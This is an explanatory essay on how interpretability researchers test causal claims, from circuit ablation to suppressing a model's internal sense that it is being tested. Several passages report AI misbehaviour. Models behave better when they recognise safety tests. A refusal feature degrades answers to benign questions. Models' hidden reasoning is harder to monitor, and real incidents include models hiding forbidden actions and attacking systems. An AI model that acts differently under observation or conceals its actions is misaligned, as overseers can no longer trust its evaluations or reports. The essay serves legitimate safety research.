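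### Testing a proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect-object circuit by three criteria. In the table, F(M) is the full model's score, and F(C) is its score with everything outside circuit C ablated. K is any set of components in C, and C∖K is the circuit with K ablated too.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) |
| Completeness | F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every K |
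| Minimality | For each component v in C, there is some K such that ablating v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially |

In the earlier example, components A and B both equal 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is. A circuit containing only A is faithful, because it also outputs 1. It isn't complete, because ablating A leaves the full model's output at 1 but reduces the circuit's to 0. Adding B makes the circuit complete. Ablating B alone doesn't change the output, but ablating it after A changes the output from 1 to 0, so B passes the minimality test.

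The indirect-object circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the full value. Completeness is much harder to test because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets K, so researchers can only sample them or search for bad cases.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the ablation method. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The circuit contributes 3 to this score and the rest of the model contributes 1, for a total of 4. To measure faithfulness, researchers must replace the output of the rest of the model with some other value.

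| Replacement for the rest of the model's output | Its contribution | F(C) | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on another question with the same answer | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| Average over equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Output on a question with the opposite answer | −1 | 2 | 50% |

All three percentages are correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the researchers say which replacement they used. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that scores also change when researchers ablate the connections between components instead of the components themselves.

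Averaging a circuit's score across prompts can also hide failures. If components outside the circuit lower the full model's score on one prompt, ablating them might raise the score to 150% of the full model's. If the circuit reaches only 50% on another prompt, the average is 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt.

### Suppressing the features in a traced explanation

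In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrives at a particular answer. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's MLP layers with millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. The graph shows the features that are active on one prompt, with arrows showing how much each contributes to later features and to the output.

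The graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output in a different way from the original model. For example, on one prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a long chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into a single early step. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model does work through the chain, the graph misrepresents the mechanism.

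The researchers therefore test a graph by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the substitute model and the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, so the graphs predict effects in nearby layers much better than effects in distant ones.

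The tests of individual graphs were less strict than one might assume from these figures. The researchers usually suppressed several related features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the predicted direction. They also tried the intervention at several layers and used the layer where the effect was largest. Success at a layer picked this way is weaker evidence than success at a layer chosen in advance.

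Attribution graphs also hold the model's attention fixed, so they can't show why a head attends to one word and not another. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a case where the model's behavior is explained mostly by which words its heads attend to. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

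An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at earlier positions, and copies information mostly from the positions that match best. Goel and colleagues found that an interaction between harm features in the keys and a refusal feature in the query reduced attention to the correct answer. When they suppressed only this refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%, recovering about 87% of what had been lost.

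Restoring a correct answer is better evidence than spoiling one, because many changes can damage a model, but few would make it more accurate. The result strongly suggests that the refusal feature contributes to the errors. The result is weaker evidence that the feature acts through attention, since suppressing it could also make the model more willing to answer in some other way. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

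The choice of features adds another uncertainty. Leask and co-workers found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder captured information missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Features from the larger one could often be broken down into combinations of other features. Suppressing a feature can therefore show that it matters without showing that the model's own computation is divided into those features.

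### Decompositions that must survive ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that transcoders describe a model using functions of a different form from its own, which makes it hard to tell which of the model's weights perform a computation or to predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Their alternative, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), breaks up the weights themselves.

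VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns called subcomponents. For each input, it estimates which subcomponents the model needs, and training pushes this number down. Training also requires that the output stay nearly the same when the other subcomponents are wholly or partly removed, in any combination. In simplified form, the ablated matrix is:

$$W(m) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c = 1 \text{ if } c \text{ is needed}, \quad 0 \le m_c \le 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

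Here u and v are the two directions that define a subcomponent, and m is the fraction of it that remains.

The requirement covers every combination because the effects of harmful removals can cancel out. Suppose a method labels 100 subcomponents as unnecessary, but 50 of them each add 0.1 to the right answer's logit and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged. Removing each one with probability one half typically changes it by about 0.5, and removing only the 50 that help lowers it by 5. An earlier version of the method tested random combinations, which would rarely expose this problem. VPD instead searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

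Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 Small. They report that VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, and that its parts were about as easy to interpret. The parts it found in the attention layers often spanned several heads, which suggests that ablating one head at a time can remove only part of a computation instead of isolating the whole. They also used the decomposition to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected.

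This is a much harder standard than surviving a single ablation, but nobody can check every combination, so a search may miss the worst one. Because training rewards surviving these removals, surviving the same kind of removal is not independent confirmation. Successful edits are more convincing because they test a prediction that training didn't directly optimise.

A part labeled unnecessary can still have a role in the mechanism. In the example where either A or B can produce the output, a decomposition could label A as necessary and B as unnecessary. The output would survive any removal of B because A is always kept, but B would produce the output if A failed. The test therefore establishes which parts are enough for an input, but it could leave out a backup that a complete circuit would include.

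### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

A model may behave well in a safety test partly because it recognises the test. Developers can check for this by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and measuring whether it behaves worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the report on testing that accompanied the model's release, includes a detailed example.

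The researchers gave the model 100 artificial scenarios in which it had an opportunity to misbehave. More than 80% of the time, the model said that the scenario looked like a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then identified directions related to being tested. Some came from sparse autoencoder features, and others from the difference between the model's activations on contrasting statements, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation.

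Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing most of them left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and suppressing the most effective raised it to 8 or 9%. As a control, the researchers disturbed the model equally strongly along ten random autoencoder features. This reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any intervention.

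The model ran without random sampling, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour in new scenarios is less certain. The 95% interval for 8 cases in 100 is roughly 4 to 15%, and the true rate may well be nearer the bottom of that range because this direction was the strongest of several.

The effect varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model mentioned testing every time, and suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. On a set about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, some directions increased concerning behaviour more than random features did. Mostly, the model went along with harmful instructions more often, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

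### What a change in behaviour shows

The random features rule out the simplest objection, that any disturbance of this size would make the model misbehave, but not more specific side effects. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine recognition of a test with something about ethical behaviour, though it considers this unlikely because the contrasting statements didn't mention good or bad conduct. A better control would use directions that are equally active in these scenarios but represent something else, such as setting or style.

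Suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the modified model took a harmful action without discussing it first, whereas models that misbehave without any intervention usually write out their reasoning about it. The researchers suggest the model may have carried out every available action without considering the ethics, or the intervention may have made it reason worse.

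The strength of the intervention also matters, as dose does in an ablation. Suppression here means pushing the activations away from a direction. If the direction's signal is 2 during tests and 0 in ordinary use, subtracting 2 during a test returns the signal to its ordinary value, but subtracting 5 gives −3, which occurs in neither situation. Misbehaviour at −3 would show that the direction can influence behaviour, but it would be a poor estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

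To test whether these signals matter without any intervention, Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. The system card concludes that the features explain a small part of the natural variation in behaviour. Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that recognising tests somewhat improved the model's results, but they don't support a precise estimate of how much.

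### What the absence of a change shows

A null result can support the conclusion that a model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test only if the suppression of that recognition worked. On the financial-crime scenarios, the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time before suppression, and suppression reduced this only in some cases. There was little sign that the intervention had changed how the model interpreted the situation, so the absence of misbehaviour is weak evidence about how recognising a test affected its behaviour in these scenarios.

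A model that stops mentioning a test may still represent one. Several directions could carry the same information, or later layers could compensate for losing one. A developer could suppress the directions together and then train a new probe to tell tests from real use. If the probe still succeeds, information about testing has survived. If it fails and the model continues to behave well, the null result becomes more persuasive, though a nonlinear signal might remain.

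A positive control also helps, by showing that the method can detect a larger effect where one exists. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on the earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppression almost eliminated talk of testing and increased misbehaviour considerably more than in the final version. This difference supports the view that training had improved the final model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests, though the directions might also have worked less well on the final version.

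The problem has since become more pressing. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

Newer tools can also detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. On Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where this seemed to happen.

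A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains information about the activations. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and even a true description would not show that the model uses that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Suppression is most useful at this stage, for testing a specific suspicion.

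### Unstated assumptions

All of these uses depend on assumptions that the experiment itself may not test. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state these identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a particular causal conclusion. For example, researchers who conclude from a patching result that a certain pathway produces a behaviour must assume that the patch didn't act through a dormant pathway. If ablating a concept doesn't change the behaviour, they can conclude that the concept doesn't matter only if they assume that the ablation removed all of it.

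Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness or the size of an ablation effect as if it established the causal claim by itself, and three more did so in part. The other two clearly distinguished the measure from the causal claim, and both were about the failings of interpretability methods.

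In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found none with a section on assumptions. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a measure in place of an argument, depending on how the researchers resolved the two coders' disagreements.

The second audit is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details, which would rarely reveal whether the main text had a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed. Their kappa for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the first audit, a coder read ten papers more closely, but no second coder checked the results. Lin and Liu had also chosen those papers deliberately, so they can't show how common the problem is.

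The audit can also miss a test that goes by another name. It records no test of assumptions in the indirect-object study, but Wang and colleagues directly tested whether their circuit included everything relevant, which they called completeness. They searched for sets of heads that would make the circuit and the full model disagree.

Lin and Liu's proposal is sensible whatever the exact counts are. They want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They accept that this could turn into boilerplate. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card already does much of this in its discussion of suppression, though it doesn't use their terms. It names rival explanations, tests one with random features, and gives reasons for doubting another.

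### Less ambitious goals

Some leading laboratories now focus less on explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how these interact to produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

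One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

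A monitor can work even if the signal it reads has no effect on behaviour. Causation matters more for the team's other growing task, investigating why models have misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. If investigators suspect that a particular belief about the situation led a model to act, they can rerun the recorded case with the representation of that belief suppressed, and compare the result with equally strong changes to other representations. A clear difference would support that explanation of the incident, even without a complete account of the model. Investigators would need further cases to know whether the same cause operates elsewhere.
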